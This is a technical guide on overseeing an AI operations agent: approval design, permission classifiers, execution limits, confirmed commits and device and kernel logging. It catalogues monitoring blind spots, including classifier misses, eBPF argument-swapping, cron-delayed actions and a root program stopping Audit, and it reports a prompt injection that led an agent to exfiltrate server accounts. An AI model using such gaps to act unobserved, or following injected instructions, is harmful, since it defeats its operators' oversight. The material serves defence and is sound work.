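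The approval screen for port 12 should therefore include the two VLAN lists, the number of virtual machines behind the port, and the ticket. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user can recover from the action. For port 12, the screen could show that the switch will restore the old list after five minutes unless someone confirms the new one. For a snapshot deletion, it would show that the action is permanent.

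### How well people and classifiers review changes

The most extensive figures on approval come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one prompt per session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

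*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study, found more encouraging results. Participants who approved actions by hand accepted 40.3% of those that exceeded the agent's task. Participants who had written their own rules in advance accepted 66.8% of the excessive actions that still reached them, but the rules had already filtered what they saw, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The large gap between this study and Anthropic's suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task, the number of prompts and what people expect to find. An engineer who will have to repair any resulting outage may well read more carefully than a paid tester working in somebody else's code.

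Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan. This supports one approval for all of CHG-4830 instead of 20 separate prompts, provided that the approval covers the exact commands. If the approved plan said only "add VLAN 210 to the hosts", the agent could still omit a word from a command.

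Claude Code also has an auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it has been the default for every plan since version 2.1.283. A company that uses Claude Code for operations should set the mode centrally, because an update can change the default.

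Independent results are much worse for ambiguous cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 software operations scenarios, partly because it didn't check file edits, which the agent could use to make changes. The test deliberately used difficult cases, and it probably used an earlier version of the classifier, since the paper cites older Anthropic figures.

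The trunk mistake is more like these ambiguous cases than an obviously destructive command. The faulty command is ordinary, and a classifier can't detect the harm without port 12's current VLAN list. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns about missing context, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At the example site, a classifier is more useful as an extra check on changes that no person sees.

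*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests an approach in which a reviewer judges each command after it runs, taking its consequences into account. If the reviewer blocks the command, the harness undoes it and returns the reason to the agent. This works in a software container, where the harness controls all the files. On a live switch, a command that disconnects virtual machines would do so before the reviewer could block it.

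### Count how often an approval is used

An agent can carry out a change more than once on a single approval. Suppose an engineer approves a snapshot of a large file server. The hypervisor creates it, but the reply never reaches the agent. After the request times out, the agent sends it again, and the hypervisor creates a second snapshot, which may fill the storage.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, with four causes of uncertainty. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The overall rate will be far lower in practice because these failures are uncommon in normal operation. However, the failures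 are most likely during a network fault, when a repeated change can do the most damage.

Single-use tokens don't solve the problem. They prevent the agent from using the same token twice, but a system that remembers only old tokens will issue a new one for the same approval. Xu and colleagues instead keep a permanent record that links the approval to an exact action and a maximum number of executions. At the example site, the gateway could work as follows:

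1. The engineer approves one snapshot of the file server. The gateway stores the approval's number, the exact request and a limit of one execution.
2. Before it contacts the hypervisor, the gateway marks that execution as "prepared". Any other request under this approval now fails, even if it comes from a second agent at the same moment.
3. The hypervisor creates the snapshot, and the gateway marks the execution as "committed".
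4. If no reply arrives, the execution stays "prepared". The gateway then has to find out what happened and can't simply start again.

The last step depends on the device. In Xu and colleagues' design, each execution has a fixed key and the target is idempotent, meaning that it returns the earlier result if it receives the same key twice. If the target isn't idempotent, the record limits the number of approved attempts but can't guarantee that the change takes effect only once. Most switches and hypervisors don't accept such keys, so the gateway has to read the device's state first. If it names the snapshot after the ticket, it can look for that name before it tries again. Adding VLAN 210 to port 12 is safe to repeat because the second attempt changes nothing.

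The gateway also has to recognise the same action in different words, such as a full Cisco command and its abbreviation. In a test with 648 pairs of requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of reworded repeats that got through from 13.9% to 0.9%. The design also depends on tools being labelled correctly. When Xu and colleagues wrongly marked tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of the unsafe actions in their tests went through.

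The record must survive a rollback. If the switch undoes a faulty VLAN change at 00:47, the agent may find VLAN 210 missing and apply the same faulty command again under the old approval. Shah and Kathrotia include this failure in their tests. A rollback or retry may cut or replay the conversation, so the protected store that holds the approvals should also hold their counts.

### Apply the change to one port, then the rest

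After approval, ordinary software should apply the exact commands that the engineer saw. Asking the agent to write them again for each port gives it 20 chances to make a new mistake. In Liu and colleagues' tests, versions of the same template that differed only in names, addresses and similar details often produced different results.

At the example site, the software could change one port, then four, then the remaining fifteen. With five minutes of measurement after each stage, the rollout takes about 15 minutes, compared with 100 for one port at a time. A mistake in the first stage affects 15 virtual machines rather than all 300. The first port should belong to the host whose outage would matter least, and no stage should include so many web servers that the load balancer pool falls below its minimum.

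The monitoring software, not the agent, should take the measurements. Before the change, it records which of the host's virtual machines respond, because one may already be off. Afterwards, it checks that the same machines still respond, that the host's management address responds, and that port 12's VLAN list matches the prediction. A successful change to the first port mainly rules out errors that all the ports share. If port 7 of another switch has an unusual VLAN list, only a comparison for that port will reveal the problem.

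### Confirmed commit

A confirmed commit is a configuration change that the device undoes unless someone confirms it within a set time. NETCONF includes it as an option, and Juniper switches support it on the command line. On many Cisco switches, the command `configure terminal revert timer 5` starts a five-minute timer, and `configure confirm` makes the changes permanent. This works only if the switch already keeps an archive of its configurations.

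Suppose the trunk mistake has passed every earlier check and reaches port 12:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:42:00 | The software starts a five-minute timer and applies the faulty command |
| 00:42:01 | hv-03 and its 15 virtual machines lose their connection |
| 00:42:30 | The monitoring software gets no answer from them, withholds confirmation and stops the rollout |
| 00:47:00 | The timer expires, and the switch restores VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40 |
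| 00:47:30 | The virtual machines answer again |

The monitoring software could shorten the outage to about half a minute with `configure revert now`. The timer is most valuable when the mistake cuts off the switch itself, because commands can no longer reach it. A shorter timer reduces the outage but may undo a good change before the network has settled. Only a separate account should be able to confirm changes, since an agent that wrongly believes its change succeeded would confirm it.

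The software should also save the configuration only after confirmation. If it saves the faulty list at 00:42:10, the switch will load that list the next time it restarts, even though the timer restored the old one. On Cisco switches, the reversal restores the whole earlier configuration, so it also undoes any changes another engineer made during those five minutes.

A confirmed commit restores the previous settings, but it can't undo the effects of the change. Users who were connected to the 15 virtual machines lose their sessions, and a file transfer may stop halfway. If the hypervisors automatically restart machines when a host stops responding, some may already be running on other hosts by 00:47, and restoring the VLAN list won't move them back.

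Most of the agent's other actions, such as deleting a snapshot or rebooting a server, have no such timer. Returning web-07 to its snapshot after a bad patch would also discard any data written since the snapshot. For these actions, the company can get part of the same protection by changing one server first and delaying deletions. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which holding external actions in a buffer until a check had passed reduced irreversible mistakes.

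## Collect records from switches, routers and load balancers

Some faulty changes will pass every check, and engineers will then need device records to work out what happened. These records come from the switch, load balancer or server where the action took place, and they are more reliable than the agent's own report, provided that the agent can't change the device's log settings. They also cover actions taken by someone who steals the agent's key and uses it outside the harness.

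Network equipment can record commands, the resulting configuration, or the effect on traffic. For the trunk mistake, a command record contains `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` and the name `agt-maint-01`. A configuration record contains port 12's new VLAN list, and a traffic record shows that machines on hv-03 stopped answering. Most sources record only one of these, so the company needs several.

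### Commands typed on a switch

The TACACS+ server that authorises the agent's commands can also record them, which is called accounting. For each command, the switch sends the server the account, the time, the command and usually the address the agent logged in from. RFC 8907, published by the internet standards body IETF, allows the server to confirm a record only after storing it and requires it to return an error otherwise.

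An accounting record shows that the agent entered a command, but not what the command changed. To identify which port the command changed, an engineer has to find the earlier command `interface GigabitEthernet1/0/12` in the same session. If the agent has two sessions open on sw-17, the engineer also needs the terminal line number to tell them apart.

Some products leave refused commands out of their accounting records. Oracle's *Accounting Message Exchange*, for example, describes a gateway for internet calls that records only the commands its server has authorized. A refused command may be the first sign that an agent is exceeding its task, so the company should also keep the server's log of authorization decisions. Both the log and the accounting records need protection. RFC 8907 warns that an attacker who can intercept TACACS+ traffic can alter the accounting records, and that some devices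 include passwords and keys in those records.

Switches also send short text messages to a central collector through a standard called syslog. On Cisco switches, an administrator has to turn on messages about configuration changes. STIG Viewer's *Cisco IOS Switch NDM Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a copy of a US defence security guide, treats a switch that doesn't record such changes as a failed check. The settings are short:

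```
archive
 log config
  logging enable
  logging size 1000
  hidekeys
  notify syslog
```

The `hidekeys` line keeps passwords out of the log, and `notify syslog` sends each entry to the collector. The device itself keeps only 100 entries by default, according to NetworkLessons' *Configuration Change Notification and Logging*. A VLAN change takes about three entries, so the list would cover roughly the last 33 VLAN changes.

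The list on the switch is a poor substitute for the collector. In an example from Cisco support forum user alancelliott, syslog messages include the time, which the switch's own list lacks. According to Cisco's documentation for an old release, the copy that survives a restart also omits the account and source address.

The times in alancelliott's messages start with an asterisk, which on Cisco equipment means the clock isn't synchronised with a trusted source. If the clocks on sw-17 and the load balancer differ by a minute, an engineer can't tell whether the VLANs disappeared before or after web-07 stopped responding. All devices should therefore use the same time servers.

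*Configuration Change Logging ignores the configuration downloads* (2006) describes a Cisco router that logged the commands a user typed but logged nothing when the user loaded a whole configuration file. Cisco may have fixed this in the 20 years since. An engineer can check by loading a harmless change from a file and looking for it in the collector.

### Changes made through an API

An agent that changes port 12 through NETCONF or gNMI doesn't type a command, so command accounting may not record the change. In *Accounting in NETCONF and RESTCONF*, Jethanandani (2017) noted that devices produced accounting records for NETCONF and RESTCONF but that nobody had defined a common format. He proposed one that included the account, the setting, its new value and whether the device permitted the change, but the draft expired.

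Support therefore depends on the vendor. According to feature notes by Leung and Wang of Arista, an administrator can enable accounting on Arista switches for gNMI and gNOI, a related interface for operations such as reboots. The switch can send these records to the TACACS+ server or syslog. Arista added support for long command arguments in TACACS+ accounting in April 2026, so older versions may cut off a long VLAN list, which is worth testing.

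OpenConfig, a group that writes vendor-neutral models for network equipment, has defined a more complete accounting service. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a single record format for the shell, the command line, the web interface, NETCONF, RESTCONF and gNMI. A record can include the user's identity and role, the principal from an SSH certificate, the network addresses, the command or request, and whether the device permitted it. A flag marks any command or request that the device truncated.

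A collector that loses its connection can request the records from a given time onwards, and the device marks its reply if its history doesn't go back that far. OpenConfig (2024) also defines counters of the records that each interface has produced. If the counter for NETCONF on sw-17 rises by 40 overnight and the collector received 37 records, three are missing. The example site would have to check whether its switches support the service.

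### The resulting configuration

A switch can notify the monitoring software whenever its configuration changes. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF) Base Notifications* (Bierman, 2012) defines a message that includes the account, the session, the source address, the part of the configuration that changed and the type of edit, but not the new value. For the trunk mistake, the message would show that `agt-maint-01` replaced a setting on port 12, but not that this removed four VLANs. Nokia has added its own field for the value, as shown in its *Example of netconf-config-change notification*.

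The standard also makes some useful details optional. A switch doesn't have to report changes from the command line, and it may name a larger part of the configuration than the one that changed. An example from IP Infusion, which makes switch software, shows a command-line change reported with the user's name and a session number of zero, which means the change came from outside NETCONF.

The message also shows whether a change was made to the running configuration or to the one that the switch loads at its next restart, so an engineer can see whether anybody saved the faulty VLAN list. A separate message reports when a confirmed commit starts, completes or times out. The timeout message includes no account because the device itself reversed the change.

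To detect the trunk mistake directly, the monitoring software needs the VLAN list, which it can subscribe to through gNMI. OpenConfig's *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* describes a protocol designed to cover both configuration and measurements. Nokia describes several kinds of subscription, including one that sends a value at fixed intervals and one that sends it only when it changes. The second kind suits VLAN lists. Nokia states that each message contains the new value, so the monitoring software keeps the previous list and compares the two to find that VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40 are missing. The update doesn't name the account that made the change.

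YANG-Push is a similar service for devices that use the IETF's standards. *Subscription to YANG Notifications for Datastore Updates* (Clemm and Voit, 2019) requires a device to tell the subscriber when it can't deliver the promised updates. If the connection fails, the subscription ends or pauses, so the monitoring software can distinguish a lost connection from a period without activity.

Subscriptions can still miss changes. Under YANG-Push, a device may accept an on-change subscription that includes items it can't report that way, then leave those items out. Nokia's gNMI service covers all configuration changes but only selected operational data. A heartbeat, which resends an unchanged value from time to time, helps confirm that a subscription still works, but Juniper's *gNMI Subscription* lists a heartbeat setting as unsupported for configuration. Engineers should change a VLAN on a spare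 port of each switch model and confirm that the update arrives.

Some subscriptions also have a dampening period, a minimum wait between updates. Suppose the period is 60 seconds and the trunk mistake happens just after sw-17 sends an update. If an engineer reverses the mistake 30 seconds later, the next update under YANG-Push lists VLANs 10, 20, 30 and 40 again. The unchanged value shows that something happened, but the collector never receives the faulty list. The company can set the dampening period to zero for VLAN lists, since they seldom change.

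The simplest configuration record is a saved copy. Software fetches the full configuration under `mon-read-01`, stores it as a new version, and compares it with the last one:

```
 interface GigabitEthernet1/0/12
-  switchport trunk allowed vlan 10,20,30,40
+  switchport trunk allowed vlan 210
```

This works on almost any device, captures changes however they were made, and keeps the old list in case an engineer has to restore it. It doesn't identify who made the change. Nightly copies alone will miss a mistake that somebody repairs before morning, so a configuration message from syslog should also trigger a copy.

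### The effect on traffic

Port counters total the data a switch sends and receives on each port. After the trunk mistake, sw-17 stops sending the old VLANs' traffic to hv-03, so the "sent" counter for port 12 almost stops rising. The "received" counter may keep rising, because the virtual machines keep trying to send and some switches count this traffic before discarding it, so an alarm based only on received data could miss the outage.

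Flow records can identify affected machines that have traffic at the time, which counters can't do. A flow is a series of packets with the same source, destination, protocol and ports, and a flow record is a summary of one flow. IPFIX is the standard for exporting these records. At the example site, the router that connects the VLANs could export them. If a backup server contacts a file server on hv-03 after the mistake, the router records five packets to the file server and none back.

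Flow records don't include commands or accounts, and the router has no record of traffic that stays within one VLAN. Some equipment also examines only about one packet in a thousand, which is enough for traffic statistics but can easily miss a short connection attempt. The router exports a flow record after a period of silence, often 15 seconds. For long connections, it also exports a record whenever a separate time limit expires, which is 30 minutes by default on many Cisco devices. The company should shorten that limit to a minute if it wants to use these records during an outage.

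### Load balancers

A load balancer's audit log lists administrative changes. On BIG-IP, an entry typically includes the account, the interface, the changed object and whether the request succeeded. If a gateway passes on the agent's requests, the gateway should log in to the load balancers as `agt-maint-01` too. If the two load balancers copy their configuration to each other, a single change can appear in both logs.

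Load balancers can take a server out of service in several ways, so anyone reading an entry for a pool change needs to check which one it records. BIG-IP, for example, can disable web-07, which lets existing connections finish and still admits returning users whose sessions belong to that server. It can also force web-07 offline, which lets only existing connections continue, or delete it from the pool.

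The audit log is less useful for certificates and traffic rules. It may show that somebody replaced a website's certificate, but not whether the new one is valid for that site. To check this, the monitoring software can connect to the website as a user would and record the certificate's fingerprint, names and expiry date. Traffic rules can be long scripts, and changing one line can send every request to the wrong pool. The log entry may not contain the full script, so the company should save each version, as it does with switch configurations.

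A load balancer runs regular health checks to test whether each server, such as web-07, responds. A check that only opens a connection can succeed while the website returns errors, so a better check requests a page and looks for expected text. The log usually records only changes of state, such as "up" to "down", and these entries don't name a user account because no user caused them.

Connection counts show whether users were connected to a server when something happened to it. Before the reboot, the count for web-07 should fall to zero. If it is still 85, the reboot will cut off 85 connections. After web-07 returns to the pool, its count should rise within about a minute, unless the website has almost no visitors at that hour.

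### The trunk mistake in the records

Suppose the agent makes the trunk mistake on sw-17 at 00:42:16 on 14 October, before the company has added the TACACS+ rule that requires "add" or any automatic reversal. The company collects every source described above, the load balancer marks a server as down 16 seconds after its last good reply, and all clocks agree. In simplified form, these are the records:

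```
00:42:12  TACACS+        agt-maint-01, line 3: interface GigabitEthernet1/0/12
00:42:16  TACACS+        agt-maint-01, line 3: switchport trunk allowed vlan 210
00:42:16  Syslog         User:agt-maint-01 logged command:switchport trunk allowed vlan 210
00:42:16  NETCONF        agt-maint-01, session 0: port 12, replace
00:42:17  gNMI           port 12, allowed VLANs: 210
00:42:30  Health check   web-07: down
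00:42:46  Saved version  port 12: removed 10,20,30,40; added 210
00:42:50  IPFIX          backup-01 to files-02: 5 packets, no reply
00:43:00  Port counter   port 12 sent 0.1 Mbit/s, previously 84
00:43:05  LB audit log   agt-maint-01: enable web-07, status OK
```

| Source | Names the agent | Shows the lost VLANs | Shows the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACACS+ accounting | Yes | No | No |
| Syslog | Yes | No | No |
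| NETCONF notification | Yes | No | No |
| gNMI VLAN list | No | Yes, compared with the previous list | No |
| Saved version | No | Yes | No |
| Health check | No | No | Yes, for web-07 |
| IPFIX | No | No | Yes, for machines with traffic |
| Port counter | No | No | Yes, for the port as a whole |
| Load balancer audit log | Yes | No | No |

The earliest evidence of harm is the VLAN list at 00:42:17, 13 seconds before the first sign of an outage. The failed health check is ambiguous by itself because web-07 also stopped answering a few minutes earlier, when the agent rebooted it as planned. An engineer has to notice that no reboot came before the second failure. The last line is the most misleading because it would look the same if the job had gone perfectly.

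### Where the records have gaps

If the faulty VLAN list reaches sw-17 through the central controller, the switch records the change under the controller's account, so an engineer needs the controller's job record to identify the agent. The streamed VLAN list and the saved version are the same either way, so the monitoring software can still detect the mistake.

Read commands often leave no record. Cisco's change log contains only configuration commands. If all of the agent's 2,000 daily calls went to switches, the log would omit the 1,880 that only read. TACACS+ accounting can also cover read commands, but on Cisco switches an administrator must enable it separately for each privilege level, including the low level to which many read commands belong. Load balancer audit logs also tend to omit reads, although the web server behind the API may list them in its access log. Records of reads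 matter when the company suspects that an agent has read passwords or keys.

Syslog commonly uses UDP, a protocol that sends each message once and doesn't check whether it arrived. *Log Changes to Router Configurations* recommends TCP, which resends lost data, if the log serves as a security audit. If the collector is a virtual machine on hv-03, the trunk mistake disconnects it just as sw-17 reports the command responsible, so that message could easily be lost. With TCP, the switch may be able to send the message later, but only if its buffer doesn't fill first. A second collector on a different host is a better safeguard. Cisco switches can also number their messages, which makes a missing one visible.

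Polling, in which the monitoring software requests a value at fixed intervals, can miss short events. If the software polls every *T* seconds, its chance of detecting an event that lasts *d* seconds is *d/T*, if *d* is shorter than *T*. Polling port 12's VLAN list every 15 minutes would catch a five-minute mistake one time in three and a 30-second mistake one time in 30. The chance may be lower in practice because, as Clemm and Voit point out, polls can fail when the network is under stress.

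### A minimum set and a fuller set

A small company can start with command accounting, syslog, saved configurations, and the load balancers' audit and health logs. With these records, it can identify the agent, the lost VLANs and the failure of web-07. If the agent can change switches through an API, the company also needs accounting for that API.

The storage figures below are rough estimates for the example site. They assume that every tool call produces five 300-byte log lines, that a switch configuration takes 50 kilobytes, and that all 120 daily changes are on switches. They also assume 48 ports per switch, 200 bytes per port sample, 100 pool members on each load balancer, and 200 flows a second at 60 bytes each.

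| Source | Set | Usual delay | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACACS+ accounting and syslog | Minimum | About 1 second | 3 MB |
| Saved configurations, nightly and after each change | Minimum | 30 seconds after a change | 8 MB |
| Load balancer audit and health logs | Minimum | 1 second for changes, 16 for failures | Under 1 MB |
| Streamed VLAN lists, NETCONF notifications, API accounting | Fuller | About 1 second | A few MB |
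| Connection counts | Fuller | Up to 30 seconds | 60 MB |
| Port counters | Fuller | Up to 30 seconds | 1.3 GB |
| Flow records | Fuller | 15 to 60 seconds | 1 GB |

The minimum set takes up about 12 megabytes a day, or a little over 4 gigabytes a year. With the fuller set, the total is roughly 2.4 gigabytes a day, or 220 gigabytes in 90 days, almost all of it port counters and flow records. Streamed VLAN lists are the best first addition because they take up almost no space and reduce the time to detect lost VLANs from about 30 seconds to one second.

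## Collect records from servers, virtual machines and hypervisors

Network records can show that web-07 contacted an unfamiliar address, but the company needs records from the server itself to identify the program responsible. A device's own records matter even more for a server than for a switch, because one shell command on a server can start hundreds of programs.

### One tool call and the programs it starts

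In the nightly job, the agent installs patches by running a single script. The harness records the command and the reply:

```
00:34:05  tool call  web-07: sudo /usr/local/sbin/patch-job
00:35:51  result     exit code 0, 23 packages upgraded
```

The harness sends the command to web-07 and waits for the output, so it has no part in what happens during those 106 seconds. On the server, each running program, or process, can start others, which can start more. Suppose the example site hasn't yet restricted web-07's outbound connections. In simplified form, the server's own records show this tree:

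```
SSH session 311, key ID agt-maint-01:CHG-4821
└─ sudo /usr/local/sbin/patch-job
   └─ patch-job
      ├─ curl (asks the hypervisor for a recent snapshot)
      └─ dnf upgrade                      writes 1,140 files
         ├─ install script of "geo-lookup"
         │  └─ curl https://data.example.net/db
         │        connects to 203.0.113.40, port 443
         │        writes /var/lib/geo/db
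         └─ install script of "httpd"
            └─ systemctl try-restart httpd
```

The `dnf` program installs packages on Red Hat's version of Linux. One of the 23 packages included a script that downloaded a file from an outside address. Neither the agent nor the author of `patch-job` chose that connection, and the script still reported success. The download may be harmless, since some packages fetch data this way, but a package altered by an attacker could produce the same tree.

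*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes the general problem of connecting an agent's trace to the operating system's records. The trace contains what the software reported, so a tool call in it doesn't prove that the command ran. The operating system records what happened on the machine, but its record of a process doesn't identify the tool call that led to it. To explain the connection to 203.0.113.40, an engineer needs both records and a reliable way to match them.

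### Linux audit records

A program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever it opens a file, makes a connection or starts another program. The kernel's Audit system can log every system call that matches the operator's rules, but Red Hat's *Auditing the system* notes that it doesn't prevent violations.

Three rules on web-07 would capture most of the tree:

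```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=1207 -k agent-run
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F auid=1207 -k agent-net
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/etc -F perm=wa -k config
```

The first logs each program start, the second each attempted connection, and the third each change to a file under `/etc`, where Linux keeps its settings. A second copy of each rule with `b32` covers 32-bit programs. The number 1207 is the agent's account on web-07, and `auid` is the login identity. According to Red Hat's *Audit System Reference*, the system assigns this identity at login, and every later process inherits it, even after a switch to another account. The record for the unexpected download therefore contains two accounts:

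```
type=SYSCALL syscall=execve success=yes ppid=5120 pid=5121
  auid=agt-maint-01 uid=root ses=311 exe="/usr/bin/curl" key="agent-run"
type=EXECVE argc=4 a0="curl" a1="-o" a2="/var/lib/geo/db"
  a3="https://data.example.net/db"
```

The program ran as root, but the login identity can still be traced to the agent. Software can rebuild the process tree from the process numbers `pid` and `ppid` (the parent), and `ses` distinguishes two simultaneous logins by the same account. The SSH log links session 311 to the certificate's key ID, which in turn links it to the ticket. Audit normally stores accounts as numbers. STIG Viewer (2026) recommends the "enriched" format, which adds the names before writing to disk, so the record still identifies the right account if number 1207 belongs to somebody else on another server.

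A company that copies its rules from a standard security guide may record much less than it expects. Tenable's *DISA STIG Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 v1r1*, based on a US defence guide, includes a rule that logs program starts in which the real user differs from the effective user and the effective user is root. The rule matches `sudo` when the agent runs it. But when `sudo` then starts `patch-job`, both users are already root, so the rule misses the script and everything it starts. The rule is useful for detecting who gains root, but it needs to be used with the first rule above.

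The login identity can also be missing or misleading. Tenable notes that background services have none, which Audit shows as 4294967295 or "unset". When the last install script requests a restart of the web server, the service manager, not the agent's session, starts the new process, so the first two rules don't cover what the web server does next. The harness on ops-02 also lacks a login identity if it runs as a service, so the rules there should select its account instead. If an engineer logs in and starts the harness by hand, the agent's local commands will have the engineer's login identity.

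An identity can be unset after an ordinary login too. In *Linux Audit Framework question*, Grubb (2012) attributed one such case to a missing line in the login configuration that should load the `pam_loginuid` module. Thales' *Making loginuid Immutable* recommends a further setting that prevents a process from changing its identity later. Audit should also be on from the start of boot, because it may otherwise miss the actions of programs that start early, according to STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must enable auditing of processes* (2026). The agent reboots a server in every job, so this gap would recur each night.

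Records of program starts don't show everything an agent does. A Python script that deletes 10,000 files appears as one program start, and some shells can open a network connection without starting any program. The rules for connections and file changes record some of this activity. The file rule shows which process opened a configuration file for writing, but not what it wrote, so the company should keep copies of important files and compare versions, as it does with switch configurations.

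### Recorded terminal sessions

A session recording keeps the text a command printed, with its timing, so an engineer can replay it. On Linux, `sudo` can record the commands it runs, and a gateway in front of the servers can record whole SSH sessions. The recording gives the company a copy of the output that doesn't depend on the harness. If the agent reports 23 upgraded packages and the recording shows an error on the fourth, the agent's report is wrong.

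Recordings are less useful for finding hidden activity. If the `curl` command in the install script ran silently, the replay would contain no sign of the download. Recordings also keep any secrets that appear in the output, such as a password in a configuration file the agent displayed. For the example site, recordings are a useful supplement for investigations, but Audit is easier to search and much harder for a script to avoid.

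### Windows process and PowerShell logs

Windows assigns a number to each kind of event. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from a group of national security agencies, lists the events to send first to a SIEM (security information and event management system), a platform for searching security logs. Event 4688 records each new process, the account it runs under and the parent process that started it. It includes the command line, often the most informative part, only if a separate setting is turned on. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, also records each new process, as its event 1, and adds a hash that identifies the program file.

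An agent on Windows will probably do much of its work through PowerShell, but a process log would show only that PowerShell started. Event 4104 contains the text of the script that PowerShell runs, even if the agent never saved it as a file. Event 4103 lists individual commands and their parameters. The guidance also includes event 1102, which Windows records when somebody clears the security log.

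Windows has no close equivalent of the Linux login identity. A process that starts under a different account gets a new logon number, so an engineer has to link it to the original logon through event 4648, which records the use of another account's credentials. Just Enough Administration, the restricted endpoint for Windows servers, can run commands under a temporary account. The process log then records the temporary account, and the engineer needs the PowerShell transcript to see that `agt-maint-01` issued the command.

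### What the hypervisor records

The hypervisor's management system logs changes to a virtual machine as a whole. Four kinds of event matter most for the agent's work:

| Event | What the record should contain | Use in the web-07 job |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot created, deleted or restored | Account, machine, snapshot name, result | Confirm that a snapshot existed before `patch-job` started |
| Power on, off or reset | Whether the request came through the hypervisor or from inside the machine | Tell the planned reboot from a forced shutdown |
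| Machine or disk deleted | Account, machine, and whether its disks went too | Decide at once whether recovery needs a backup |
| Virtual network card changed | Old and new VLAN | Explain an outage when port 12's VLAN list is correct |

The last event is easy to forget. Moving web-07 to the wrong VLAN on the hypervisor would disconnect it, as the trunk mistake does, but sw-17 would record no configuration change.

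The account shown in these records depends on how a request reaches the host, as it does with a central network controller. In VMware's vSphere, when an agent sends a request through the central server, that server logs it under the agent's account, but the individual host logs it under `vpxuser`, the account that the central server uses. Someone who logs in directly to hv-03 may leave the full record only on that host, so the company needs logs from both the central server and the hosts.

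The hypervisor's records are especially useful when web-07 can no longer be trusted. A program with root access can stop Audit, delete local logs and set the clock back, but it can't hide from the hypervisor that the machine is running, how much it writes to disk, or which addresses it exchanges traffic with. If web-07's audit records stop while its virtual network card keeps sending data, something is wrong on the server. Many virtual switches can also export flow records, which cover traffic between two machines on hv-03 that never reaches sw-17.

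An engineer can take a snapshot of a virtual machine, including its memory, and examine it on another machine, where the suspect programs can't interfere. Restoring an old snapshot erases the newer local logs, but the hypervisor's log still shows who restored it and when.

From outside web-07, though, the hypervisor mostly observes memory, disk and network packets. It can record the connection to 203.0.113.40, but its records don't normally show that an install script opened it.

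### eBPF

Linux also lets an operator add small monitoring programs to the running kernel. This technology, eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), began as a filter for network packets. As *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains, an operator loads a program and attaches it to an event, such as the start of a process. Before the kernel accepts the program, its verifier checks that the program will finish and that it accesses memory safely. The program then runs each time the event occurs and passes a record through a buffer to software outside the kernel.

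This avoids the gaps that polling leaves. Wong and Chen tested a collector that polls the list of running processes, using a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds. The collector detected 18 of 30 instances when it polled every 20 milliseconds, and none when it polled every 500 milliseconds. The collector also lengthened their test workloads by 62% to 409%.

The processor time needed to record an event depends on the type of event. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simplest eBPF programs added 0.8% to 1.7% to the processor time of tests with 50,000 connections or process starts. Recording the creation of 50,000 files added 7% to 9%. These programs ran at the start of each operation, so they recorded attempts, including ones that the kernel then refused. Most types of eBPF program have to run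 again at the end of the operation to record its outcome, which roughly doubles their work.

A hostile program can deceive some eBPF monitors by changing a file name in memory after the monitor has read it but before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of 407 Linux system calls (69%) have an argument that can be changed this way. eBPF programs attached to the kernel's security checks resist this attack because the kernel has made its own copy of the argument by then. They also capture the outcome in a single run, so they are a good choice where a monitoring product supports them.

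### Linking a model's reply to a command

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, August 2025) describes a research system that uses eBPF to combine records of the agent's conversation with records of its effects. The system attaches eBPF programs to two functions in the encryption library that the harness uses. These programs copy each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, so nobody has to modify the harness. Other eBPF programs record the processes, files and connections that follow.

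AgentSight links a reply to a later event by three signals:

- the process descends from the harness
- the event occurs within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply
- the event's arguments contain a file name, address or command from the reply

A second language model then reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on Claude Code. In one case, a project's instructions led the agent to a web page whose hidden text got it to send the server's list of accounts to an outside address. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and its second model identified the attack. In two other cases, AgentSight helped identify an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six coding agents that blocked each other's files. All three cases are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight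 misses attacks or raises false alarms.

The links also depend on the action happening soon, in a process that descends from the harness. If an agent adds an entry to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule, and the entry runs an hour later, the new process descends from cron rather than the harness and starts long after the time window has closed.

### Following a file to the next process

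Agent-Warden, from September 2026, addresses part of this gap by marking processes and files. Cui and colleagues use four rules:

1. A process that the agent starts inherits the agent's mark.
2. A file that a marked process writes receives the mark.
3. A process that reads a marked file receives it too.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

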